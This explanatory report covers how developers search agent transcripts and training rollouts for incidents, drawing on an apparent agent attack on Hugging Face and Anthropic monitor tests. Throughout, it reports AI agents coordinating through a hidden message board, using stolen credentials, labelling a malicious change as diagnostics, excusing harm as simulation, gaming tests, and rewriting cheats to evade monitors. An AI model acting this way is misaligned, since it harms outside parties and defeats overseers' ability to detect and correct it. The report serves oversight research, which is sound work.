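The typical failure of this method is a convincing but wrong explanation. One of the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Their agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. It is therefore safer to treat each finding as a hypothesis and test it on records that the reviewer has not yet read.

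### Linking records across runs

Like the hospital's passwords in the earlier example, the message board was hard to recognise from any single run. One transcript might show an agent writing a strange folder name, and another might show a different agent listing folders and changing its plan.

To find links between runs, a developer can build a table with a row for each action, giving the run, time, account, machine or file involved, and whether the agent read or wrote. Sorting the table by file shows which runs used the same one. Comparing every pair of transcripts would be impractical, since 30,000 runs make about 450 million pairs. If the agents are supposed to work alone, the developer can check whether one run read something that another had written. This check could have exposed the message board without anyone knowing what its messages looked like.

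Shared resources also create false links. Artifactory keeps copies of packages that agents download, so two agents that install the same popular package appear connected. A link through a file that only three runs have used is much more informative than one through a package that 20,000 have installed.

Records can also be linked by account and time. Grouping by account would bring together the four runs about the hospital's passwords. Someone could avoid this by using several accounts, though similar wording might still connect them, as it did in Clio's keyword cluster. Times show the order of events, but the transcripts OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed these times and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

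After tracing messages to the runs that wrote and read them, the investigators could see how the agents organised themselves. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. Someone reading only one of those nine agents' transcripts might have seen just an agent following a request.

Links can also connect two companies' records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its anomaly detection used a language model to sort security signals, and that correlating these signals revealed the attack. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in its own response. The address of OpenAI's Artifactory and an outside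 account that the agents had used also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but neither company had made the connection from its own records alone.

### Estimating how many new kinds remain

Reviewers who keep finding new kinds of failure need some idea of when to stop. A standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the kinds that have appeared only once. Suppose reviewers have read *n* random records, each showing at most one kind of failure, and *N*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once. If they set aside one record at random, the chance that its failure appears in none of the others is *N*₁/*n*. The chance that the next record will show a new kind is therefore about

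*N*₁ / *n*.

If 12 kinds have appeared once in 10,000 records, the chance is about 0.12 per cent, or one in 830.

Reviewers who check this estimate after every record and stop as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when chance has made it too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. On records of real coding agents, their limit was lower than a standard one that does not account for repeated checking.

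The limit applies to how often new kinds of failure occur, not how severe they are, and it covers only failures that the reviewers would recognise. If reviewers stopped when the limit reached one in 10,000, an archive of 481 million records could still contain about 48,000 showing kinds of failure they had never seen.

### Turning a discovery into a filter

Once someone has found a new kind of incident, the developer can describe it, list the traces it leaves and search older records for them. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes how Docent turns a rough description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript shows it. Clusters can also reveal gaps in existing filters. When Tamkin and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of how concerning conversations were with the share that Anthropic's classifiers flagged,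 they found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

OpenAI used what it had learned from the message board to search the chains of thought from earlier training. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

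A filter built from one discovery can easily be too narrow. In May the agents wrote their notes as text files, but in July they put messages in folder names. A search for the May files would have missed the July message board, and a search for folder names beginning with "zz" would miss a board that used a different format. A developer can use the narrow search to find other records of the known incident. To look for new kinds of incident, the developer can search more broadly for runs that read what another run wrote. This broader search will flag many ordinary package downloads, so it needs a second stage to remove them.

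## Testing the search for errors and missed incidents

Almost every large search relies on an AI reviewer at some stage, and the reviewer's mistakes carry over into the reported results. A person can catch a false claim by reading the record it came from. Missed incidents are harder to catch because nothing points to the records that contain them.

### How AI reviewers go wrong

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and more than 70 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible"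 in that time without AI help.

The agents helping the investigators also made errors. Besides the agent that invented differences between two sets of transcripts, another left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found real examples of conflict between the attacking agents.

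Simple checks can catch some of these errors. If a chart covers only 900 of the 1,300 transcripts in a set, somebody should check what happened to the other 400. AI reviewers also sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues recommend making the reviewer cite the passage behind each claim.

A reviewer that accepts an agent's excuses is harder to correct, and a second reviewer is of little use if it accepts the same excuses. In the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The AI reviewer that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reviewer check the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the change had been approved by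 "the board", which was made up of the other attacking agents.

Dubois and colleagues mention an extreme form of this problem, in which the reviewer starts doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it. They recommend clearly marking where the transcript begins and ends, and telling the reviewer that its job is to grade. Wijk and colleagues also got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, but they still suspect that the summaries they could not check make the agents look better-intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

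The reviewers may also have had a conflict of interest, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol too. The investigators did not catch the reviewers lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. A reviewer from another developer might be safer, especially since AI graders sometimes favour the output of models similar to themselves. However, a company may not want to send its raw transcripts to a competitor. The attacking agents had also altered some of the records, so even a perfect reviewer could not have trusted every line.

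### What a reviewer should see

Anthropic measured a similar weakness when it ran its offline monitor on its three main incidents. The monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 and is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

| Incident | Monitor sees the model's reasoning | Monitor does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% |
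| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Flags about 50% of actions | No figure given |
| Internal research model breaks into an outside system | Catches the incident | Probably misses it |

The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that its surroundings were simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor had only the user's messages, the commands and their results.

The difference between a 1 per cent and a 50 per cent flag rate matters most when a monitor reads only a sample of the traffic. Suppose a run makes 1,000 calls to the model, and the monitor reads a random 0.2 per cent of all calls, the share Anthropic reported for some of its internal traffic. A monitor that flags half of the calls it reads has a 63 per cent chance of flagging the run at least once, compared with 2 per cent for a monitor that flags 1 per cent of them.

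The internal research model's incident is a good argument for showing reviewers the reasoning, even though the Mythos 5 result might seem to be a reason to hide it. The monitor would probably have missed the incident without the model's description of the harm it was causing.

It is safer to have the reviewer read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to keep a flag from either reading. Based on Anthropic's figures, this would probably have caught all three incidents. But it nearly doubles the reading and produces more false flags. If each reading wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, and the two readings rarely flag the same ones, people will have to check nearly 2 per cent of the harmless transcripts.

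Reviewers can start with the transcripts on which the two readings disagree. If a run looks dangerous from its commands alone but harmless once the reviewer has read the model's reasoning, the model's explanation may be true, as in an authorised exercise, or it may be the kind that misled Anthropic's monitor.

Narrower questions can help too. When fresh instances of Mythos 5 saw the results of its commands one at a time, they judged that most of the results came from real systems. A developer could show results to an AI reviewer in the same way and ask only whether each machine looks real. This wouldn't have helped with Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack.

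For a case like that, the reviewer needs a specific question about permission. Anthropic inserted questions into the Opus 4.7 transcript and had the model answer them. When asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes in 75 per cent of samples. When then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. Anthropic did not try this on a separate reviewer, but it would be sensible to have reviewers quote the line that grants permission for each machine, rather than judge whether the run looks authorised.

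The reviewer's instructions can also cause it to miss incidents. Anthropic thinks its Claude Code blocker stopped few of the internal model's actions partly because its instructions were to allow intended hacking exercises. Such an instruction keeps a reviewer from flagging nearly every security test, but it may also let through a real break-in that looks like an exercise.

### Tests with known answers

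A developer can measure how often a search fails by running it on records whose correct labels are already known. Usually, people create a labelled test set by reading a selection of records and marking which ones show an incident, and the developer compares the search's results with their labels.

Dubois and colleagues advise choosing test records from every category the AI reviewer can assign, and from both its confident and doubtful answers. People should label these records before seeing the reviewer's answers. A developer that later switches to a different AI model has to repeat the whole test, because the new model may apply the same instructions differently.

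A test set drawn only from flagged records cannot show what the search missed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, used Transluce's Docent to find particular behaviour in agent logs, and its researchers read a sample of the logs Docent flagged. This is a sound way to measure precision. If 90 of 100 flagged logs show the behaviour, precision is about 90 per cent, but the tool could have missed any number of other logs that show it.

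Measuring recall requires true incidents, and quite a lot of them. A search with recall *r* finds all *k* incidents in a test set with probability *r*^*k*, if its misses are independent. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lowest recall that a perfect score leaves plausible:

*r* = 0.05^(1/*k*).

A search that finds all seven incidents in a test could still have a recall of only 65 per cent. To support a claim of 90 per cent recall at 95 per cent confidence, the search must find 29 out of 29 incidents, and for 95 per cent recall it must find 59 out of 59. Few developers have 59 confirmed break-ins to test with.

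The test also assumes that its cases are as difficult as those in the real search. Wijk and colleagues had this problem when estimating the time of each action in the transcripts. To check their method, they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times were clustered, so nearly all the tests had other known times close by. Where known times were sparse, the method was much less reliable, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Labelled incidents have the same bias, because an incident gets a label only after somebody has found it, and the ones nobody has found are probably harder to find.

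Developers also need to keep test cases out of the reviewer's instructions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a well-known agent benchmark, had actual benchmark problems among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this after they had evaluated the agent, and they had to remove it from their analysis. A reviewer whose instructions describe a particular break-in will recognise that break-in in a test, and its score will be too high.

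#### Planted incidents

When there are too few real incidents to test a search, a developer can add simulated ones to the archive. Anthropic already has transcripts it could use. After the break-ins, it built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in about 123 of 150 runs (82 per cent). If a developer planted 100 such transcripts and its search found 90, the estimated recall would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 82 to 95 per cent.

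That estimate applies to real incidents only if they are about as easy to recognise as the planted ones. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its reasoning. Those transcripts would therefore be a good test of whether a reviewer accepts this as an excuse, but a poor test of whether the reviewer would catch a model like Opus 4.7, which openly said that its target was real.

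Simulations can also contain clues that real records don't. Anthropic mentions messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them. A reviewer that notices the odd style might flag every planted transcript, which would inflate its measured recall, or dismiss the transcripts as exercises, which would make its recall look worse than it is.

The developer should add planted transcripts to the archive at the same point as real ones, before the first scan. If the transcripts skip that scan and go directly to the AI reviewer, the developer won't learn whether the scan misses incidents. The developer also needs a private list of the planted transcripts, so that nobody reports a break-in described in one of them to the police.

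#### Finding known incidents again

Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, but its recall could still have been as low as 47 per cent, counting each incident once. For individual runs, the lower limit is 39 per cent, because one incident included four Opus 4.7 runs and the scan needed to recognise only one of them. A scan at either limit would still find all four incidents about 5 per cent of the time.

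This test assumes that the unknown incidents resemble the known ones and are in the same records. A repeat of Anthropic's July search could have found all three incidents known at the time without revealing that the transcripts containing the January incident had been omitted.

Testing a filter on the incidents it was designed around is also too easy. In a fairer test, one group builds the filter using three of the incidents and another group checks whether it finds the fourth. They then repeat this, holding out a different incident each time. Anthropic accidentally did something close to this when it scanned the omitted transcripts and found the January incident, which it had not known about. That was a fairer test than finding the other three again, but it is only one case.

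### Comparing two searches

Two independent searches of the same archive can give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back and later catches some more. If half of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

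For incidents, let search A find *n*₁, let search B find *n*₂, and let *m* be the number that both found. If the searches are independent, A should find about the same share of B's incidents as of all incidents:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*,

where *N* is the unknown total. Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose search A finds 40 incidents, search B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two searches found 46 different incidents between them, so they missed about four. A's recall is about 24/30, or 80 per cent, and B's is about 24/40, or 60 per cent.

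The calculation requires only three totals, so it can be done without labelled examples or knowing in advance how good either search is. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same method for two factory inspectors and notes that it makes no difference which items had the defects. An outside auditor could therefore calculate the estimate without reading any of a company's records, but would have to trust the company's count of the incidents that both searches found.

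The formula assumes that the two captures are independent, which is hard to achieve. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, note that in many real cases the captures depend on each other. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives an example from cancer registries, which often compare death certificates with hospital discharge records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so they overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated total is too low.

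Even a modest dependence between samples can greatly distort the estimate of missed incidents. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) works through a case with three samples. The first and third each catch half of the population. The second catches 60 per cent of those the first caught and 50 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 incidents, the three samples would find 875 and miss 125. An estimate that treats the first two samples as independent would put the number missed at about 42.

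The worst case for an incident search is a group of incidents that neither search can find. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) warns that both searchers will then overestimate how well they did. In the invented example, suppose there were 100 incidents. In 50 of them the model remarked on the harm, and in the other 50 both reviewers read its reasoning and wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. Searches A and B would still find 40 and 30 incidents, with 24 in common. The estimated total would still be 50, but the searches would have missed 54 incidents instead of four.

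Running the same AI reviewer twice is a poor form of capture–recapture because the two runs will probably agree on most incidents, and the formula will then give too low an estimate of what they missed. A better pair might be an AI reviewer that reads transcripts and a pattern search that uses only network logs, since persuasive reasoning in a transcript can't affect the logs. Dubois and colleagues also recommend comparing different methods, because people can then read the records on which the methods disagree.

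The estimate can instead be too high if the two searches specialise in different kinds of incident, because their results may then overlap little. For example, A might find incidents that the model described, while B finds those with suspicious network traffic. If each finds 20 incidents and only two are the same, the formula gives a total of 200, which could be far too high. A developer can treat the estimate as a rough minimum if it has good reason to think that its two searches tend to find the same incidents. Otherwise it can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

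The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. Suppose one search finds five incident runs and the other finds four. The estimated total is about seven if three runs appear in both, but ten if only two do. With only seven known runs in 481 million transcripts, a search like Anthropic's could not get a useful estimate this way unless it counted something more common, such as all contact with real machines outside a test.

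### Reading what the filter set aside

A more direct check is to read a random sample of the records that the search rejected. Legal document reviewers call this an elusion sample. It requires no labelled incidents or second search, but it depends on the sample being random and on readers recognising an incident when they see one.

The first stage of Anthropic's scan sent 9.2 million transcripts to the next stage and filtered out about 472 million. Suppose a team reads 3,000 of the filtered-out transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no incident. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 of the filtered-out transcripts could still show an incident, or as many as 470,000 in total. Reading the sample would take about 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per transcript, and few people would find the result reassuring.

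To rule out ten or more missed incident transcripts, the sample has to be large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of ten. By the detection formula for random samples, the fraction to read is

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26,

and 26 per cent of 472 million is about 122 million readings. That would take more than 22,000 people a year. An AI reviewer could read them for about $5 million if, as assumed earlier, the transcripts average 13,000 tokens and reading a million tokens costs $3.

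But an AI reviewer that recognises only half of the incidents has to read 244 million transcripts to support the same claim. If it recognises fewer than about 26 per cent, reading all 472 million would not be enough. A reviewer that is persuaded by reasoning like Mythos 5's could easily do that badly on the incidents that matter most, so the developer has to test the reviewer before relying on the sample.

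An elusion sample is much better at finding faults in the filter that affect many records. Suppose one of the archive's stores held five million transcripts in a compressed format that the pattern search could not read. A sample of 3,000 would include about 32 transcripts from that store, and a reader would notice the web addresses in them. By reading the sample, the developer would learn that its filter had never worked on five million records, but it would still not know whether any of them showed an incident.

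The developer should also take a separate sample of the transcripts that the AI reviewer rejected in the second stage. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, and people probably saw only a small fraction of them. If a sample of 3,000 rejected transcripts contained no incidents, the upper limit on missed incidents in this group would be about 9,200. Ruling out ten or more would take about 2.4 million readings. A sample of the same size gives a limit about 50 times lower here than for the transcripts rejected in the first stage, because this group is that much smaller. Incidents are also more likely here, since every transcript contains a sign of internet access.

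#### What a developer can certify

If a developer read 3,000 of the transcripts it had set aside and found no incidents, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about one in 1,000 of the set-aside transcripts shows an incident its readers would have recognised. After 122 million such readings, it could say that at most nine do. Even then, the search might not have worked well, because if the scan had found seven incident runs and missed nine, its recall would have been 44 per cent.

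To rule out even a single missed transcript at 95 per cent confidence, the developer would have to read 448 million of the 472 million transcripts. No practical sample could therefore have given Rep. Casar's office the assurance it asked for, that the three July incidents were the only ones.

A developer can certify which data stores it searched and the dates covered, how many test incidents of each kind the search found, and how common missed incidents could still be. A regulator could reasonably ask for all of this. A promise that the search missed nothing would be less useful, because the developer cannot know whether it is true.

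### Checking that the records are complete

All of these methods work only on the records the searcher has. To find out whether some are missing, the searcher needs a second source that recorded the same events. Wijk and colleagues used a separate copy of the agents' message board.

On their second visit to OpenAI, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the 285 or so transcripts they held at the time. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, so the first search had missed half of the traceable messages. A failed search can mean that a transcript is missing or that the searcher overlooked the right line.

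Six out of 15 was still a poor result. It suggested that most of the agents' activity in the attack was missing from the set, and a larger check by OpenAI confirmed this. OpenAI then supplied the wider set, and the investigators repeated the test with another 100 random messages. This time they told an AI agent to search every transcript exhaustively and to try other approaches if the first one failed.

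The AI reviewer traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. It traced six more to an agent in the set but could not find the action. Some of these six were sent after the agent's transcript broke off. Others were sent during periods lost when the agent's software environment reset to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of them. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending. The reviewer could not trace the remaining message to anyone.

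The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of it. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one failure in 100, up to nearly 5 per cent of the messages could have come from agents outside the set. The investigators also used the number and length of the resets to estimate the gaps within transcripts. They calculated that the transcripts were missing about 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after discovering the board, which is consistent with the tracing results.

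A sample of messages measures the share of activity, not the share of agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, excluding parts of files, from about 1,200 agents, or roughly 50 each. If another 100 agents had posted only once each, a random sample of 100 messages would have an 85 per cent chance of including none of them. An agent that only read the board could not appear in the sample, even if it had joined the attack.

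The two sources could also miss the same activity, because OpenAI had chosen the wider set by searching for the same folder and "zz" prefix that marked the sampled messages. This kind of dependence makes capture–recapture underestimate how much was missed. The investigators' other scans suggested that only a small minority of the relevant messages went elsewhere. But an agent that passed files only through an outside service could be missing from both sources, and tracing more messages from the board would not reveal it.

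## What is different about training records

OpenAI searched the training rollouts of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to find out where the agents had learned to leave each other messages. Rollouts differ from deployment logs in ways that make some searches much easier and others harder.

### How training produces rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task, usually lets it make several attempts, and has a program or another model score each one. One common method subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model to make attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The adjusted model then attempts the next tasks. A run repeats this thousands of times, so its attempts, called rollouts, come from a long series of slightly different models.

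Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a broken task that has no honest solution. Seven fail and score 0, and the eighth copies the answer from a file it was not supposed to open and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the cheating attempt is 0.875 above it. If the task had been solvable and four of the other attempts had honestly scored 1, the average would have been 0.625 and the cheating attempt only 0.375 above it. The broken task rewards cheating more than twice as strongly because no other attempt scores above 0.

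### Comparing attempts at one task

Customers seldom ask for exactly the same thing, but a reviewer of training records can compare many attempts at one task. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its program. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored, got access to the program and copied it. These invented figures show how four attempts at such a task might look:

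| Attempt | Score | Inputs tried on the hidden library | Files written outside its own folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 410 | 0 |
| B | 0.42 | 380 | 0 |
| C | 1.00 | 12 | 3 |
| D | 0.38 | 450 | 0 |

Attempt C would look much less suspicious by itself, since a capable agent might need few inputs and agents often write files. Comparing attempts this way works only if some of them are honest.

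Reviewers who read only the high-scoring attempts would miss failed break-ins. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet task needed files in Google Drive that it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory, the software store, fetch outside material. This did not work, so the attempt probably scored badly, but it was an early form of what agents did in July.

Tasks that no model can solve are also a good place to look. In ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests behind the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. ExploitGym was a test, but a developer can use its training scores to list the unsolved tasks in training too.

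Even a weak reviewer can catch a trick that recurs across many rollouts. If 100 rollouts contain the same trick and the reviewer recognises it only one time in ten, it has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of catching it at least once, provided its misses are independent.

Rollouts come from successive versions of a model, so a search can also show when a behaviour began. In February, Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to a version from before the model had learned this and discarded three days of training. But a clean sample from the first week of a run is weak evidence about the sixth, because the model keeps changing.

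Training has no customers, so no contract forbids storing the records, and reading them invades nobody's privacy. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) states that the company logs every reinforcement learning run. But no customer will complain when something goes wrong. Most websites and databases in training are also imitations, so a reviewer who sees an agent delete a database can't assume that anyone lost anything.

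### Why rewarding an incident makes it worse

Some actions in training reach real systems. On 13 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training experiments used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token, a kind of password, to look for a missing file it needed. On 26 May, agents in another research workload found six such tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity is connected to the July attack.

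If an attempt like this scores well, training also makes similar actions more likely in later versions of the model. For example, one agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its "updated" time to 22 April 2025, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to give itself administrator rights, and changed the time directly. Nobody was harmed, so this was hardly an incident, but training rewarded the model for taking over a machine when the permitted tools did not work.

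The July attack is some evidence that such lessons carry over. The internal research model that drove it had trained while agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. After OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, agents running on this model built a new board out of folder names. There is no otherwise identical model that trained without the board, so it is impossible to say how much the training contributed.

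In a more controlled test, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) in which models had cheated or could have done so. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. The test exaggerates the danger of an ordinary training run, because only some of the environments in an ordinary run are faulty. The simulation also used a language model to imitate every tool.

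### What the reviews found

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of rollouts from past training and tests. It found that agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not the only agents there, and began to reply. OpenAI believes this behavior came from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents is useful.

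Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Unauthorised probing of the surrounding computer systems also increased over part of one run, as did the serious forms of communication between agents.

These trends are probably more reliable than the rates themselves. A reviewer that recognises half of all cases will report half the true rate, but the reported rate will still double when the true rate doubles, provided later cases are as easy to recognise as earlier ones. OpenAI also says that hindsight helped it find behaviour like that in the attack, so its search may cover other kinds of misbehaviour less well.

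Anthropic measured biased reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion. It gave a language model written instructions and had it flag episodes (single training attempts) in which the trained model had recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. Anthropic reports these shares of all training episodes:

| Stage of training | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
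|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Most of this was mild. In 42 per cent of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check something. In another 19 per cent it made up an excuse for giving up, and in 16 per cent it guessed at what the answer key said. It dismissed its surroundings as unreal in only 0.5 per cent.

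The rates depend on a classifier whose mistakes could easily be as large as the differences between models. If it recognised 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other episodes, a reported rate of 2.5 per cent would mean a true rate of about 1.7 per cent. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent instead, the true rate would be about 0.6 per cent. The models also trained on different mixes of tasks, which is why Anthropic warns against comparing them directly.

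Anthropic concludes that its training does not obviously encourage biased reasoning, because the rates did not rise. That is reasonable for the average episode, but the average can stay flat even if a model learns something much worse from a small group of tasks. Anthropic therefore also searched for the pattern from the PyPI incident, in which a model justifies harmful behaviour by saying that everything is simulated.

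The pattern appeared in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes and was concentrated in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks were faulty, and their intended solution was unavailable. The model then tried workarounds such as inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other people's accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that this was only a sandbox.

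Anthropic estimated the rate by sampling episodes from families of related tasks and weighting the results by family size. In certain interactive computer and website tasks, the rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65 per cent early in training and 0.14 per cent late in training. The late rate was 0.21 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.022 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The models were right that the websites in these tasks were imitations. Anthropic suspects that so much simulated training may bias its models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

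### How developers monitor training

According to its April update, Anthropic checks its environments before training, looking for ways to cheat and for instructions that do not match the scoring. During training, AI monitors read episodes as the model produces them. This monitoring is separate from the offline monitoring of staff use, which did not cover reinforcement learning at the time.

Anthropic tested a key part of the training monitor on realistic examples of cheating. That part detected about 90 per cent of the tricks often enough to rate them as severe problems if they appeared in training. The monitor had trouble with agents that did only the graded part of a task, and with an agent that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also missed a trick that the prompt had described as permitted. The 90 per cent figure applies to kinds of trick that occur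 repeatedly, and Anthropic concedes that the monitors may not reliably catch serious actions that occur only rarely in training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and exploitable scoring. The flagged environments returned to training only after they were fixed.

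OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than research workloads. Since the attack, it has extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

### Should a flag lower the score?

A developer that finds cheating in its rollouts could simply have the reviewer's flags reduce the score. There is a serious argument against this:

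1. Training makes whatever raises the score more likely, however the model achieved it.
2. If a flag lowers the score, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by making it harder to recognise.
3. No reviewer recognises every form of a behaviour, so some attempts will escape by chance.
4. Where cheating helps with a task, a cheating attempt that escapes scores higher than an honest failure, so training makes that form of cheating more likely.
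5. The number of flags then falls whether the cheating has stopped or only changed its form, and the reviewer cannot tell the developer which.

Review results should stay out of the score so that the developer can still see what the model does.

Suppose an honest failure scores 0, an undetected cheat scores 1 and a flagged cheat scores −1. The reviewer catches 90 per cent of open cheating but only 10 per cent of disguised cheating. Open cheating then scores −0.8 on average and disguised cheating +0.8, so training discourages open cheating and encourages disguised cheating. If the model switches from open to disguised cheating but still cheats in 10 per cent of its attempts, the share of attempts flagged falls from 9 to 1 per cent, which would look to the developer like a large improvement.

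The first two steps are hard to dispute, and there is some evidence for the next two. Anthropic took cheating transcripts that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less detectable. After one rewrite, every trick still counted as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 rewrites and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the tricks no longer did. So a model can find ways to disguise cheating if it gets enough feedback. But Mythos Preview had been told to hide the cheating, and training on flags would give it only a score, not the monitor's reasoning. On the other hand, training allows far more than 50 attempts.

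During the training that Anthropic rolled back in February, Mythos Preview also exploited a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automated graders by erasing their outputs or tampering with message logs. The models wrote about these attempts openly in their chains of thought. We would expect this from the argument if the graders affected the score and the chain of thought did not, but it doesn't prove that penalising the chain of thought would have made the models hide their plans.

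Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning out of the score for this reason, but it has failed several times. In April it disclosed that an error had let the scoring code see the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer episodes, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. According to a summary of the company's August risk report by Webull, an investment platform, the figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is at least 2.7 per cent, and the target is below 0.1 per cent.

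These leaks make the rates of biased reasoning harder to interpret. Mythos Preview's rate fell by about half during training, perhaps because the model reasoned this way less often or because it wrote such reasoning down less often. The leak was limited to certain tasks and may have had little effect, but the classifier cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

#### Objections

If flags do not affect the score, the model can keep earning rewards for behaviour the developer knows is bad. OpenAI plans to use "alignment reward models" throughout reinforcement learning to identify unsafe behaviour and discourage it through the score. Its chain-of-thought monitors could still be an independent check if their results stayed out of the reward, but it is unclear from the plan whether the reward models will also read the chain of thought.

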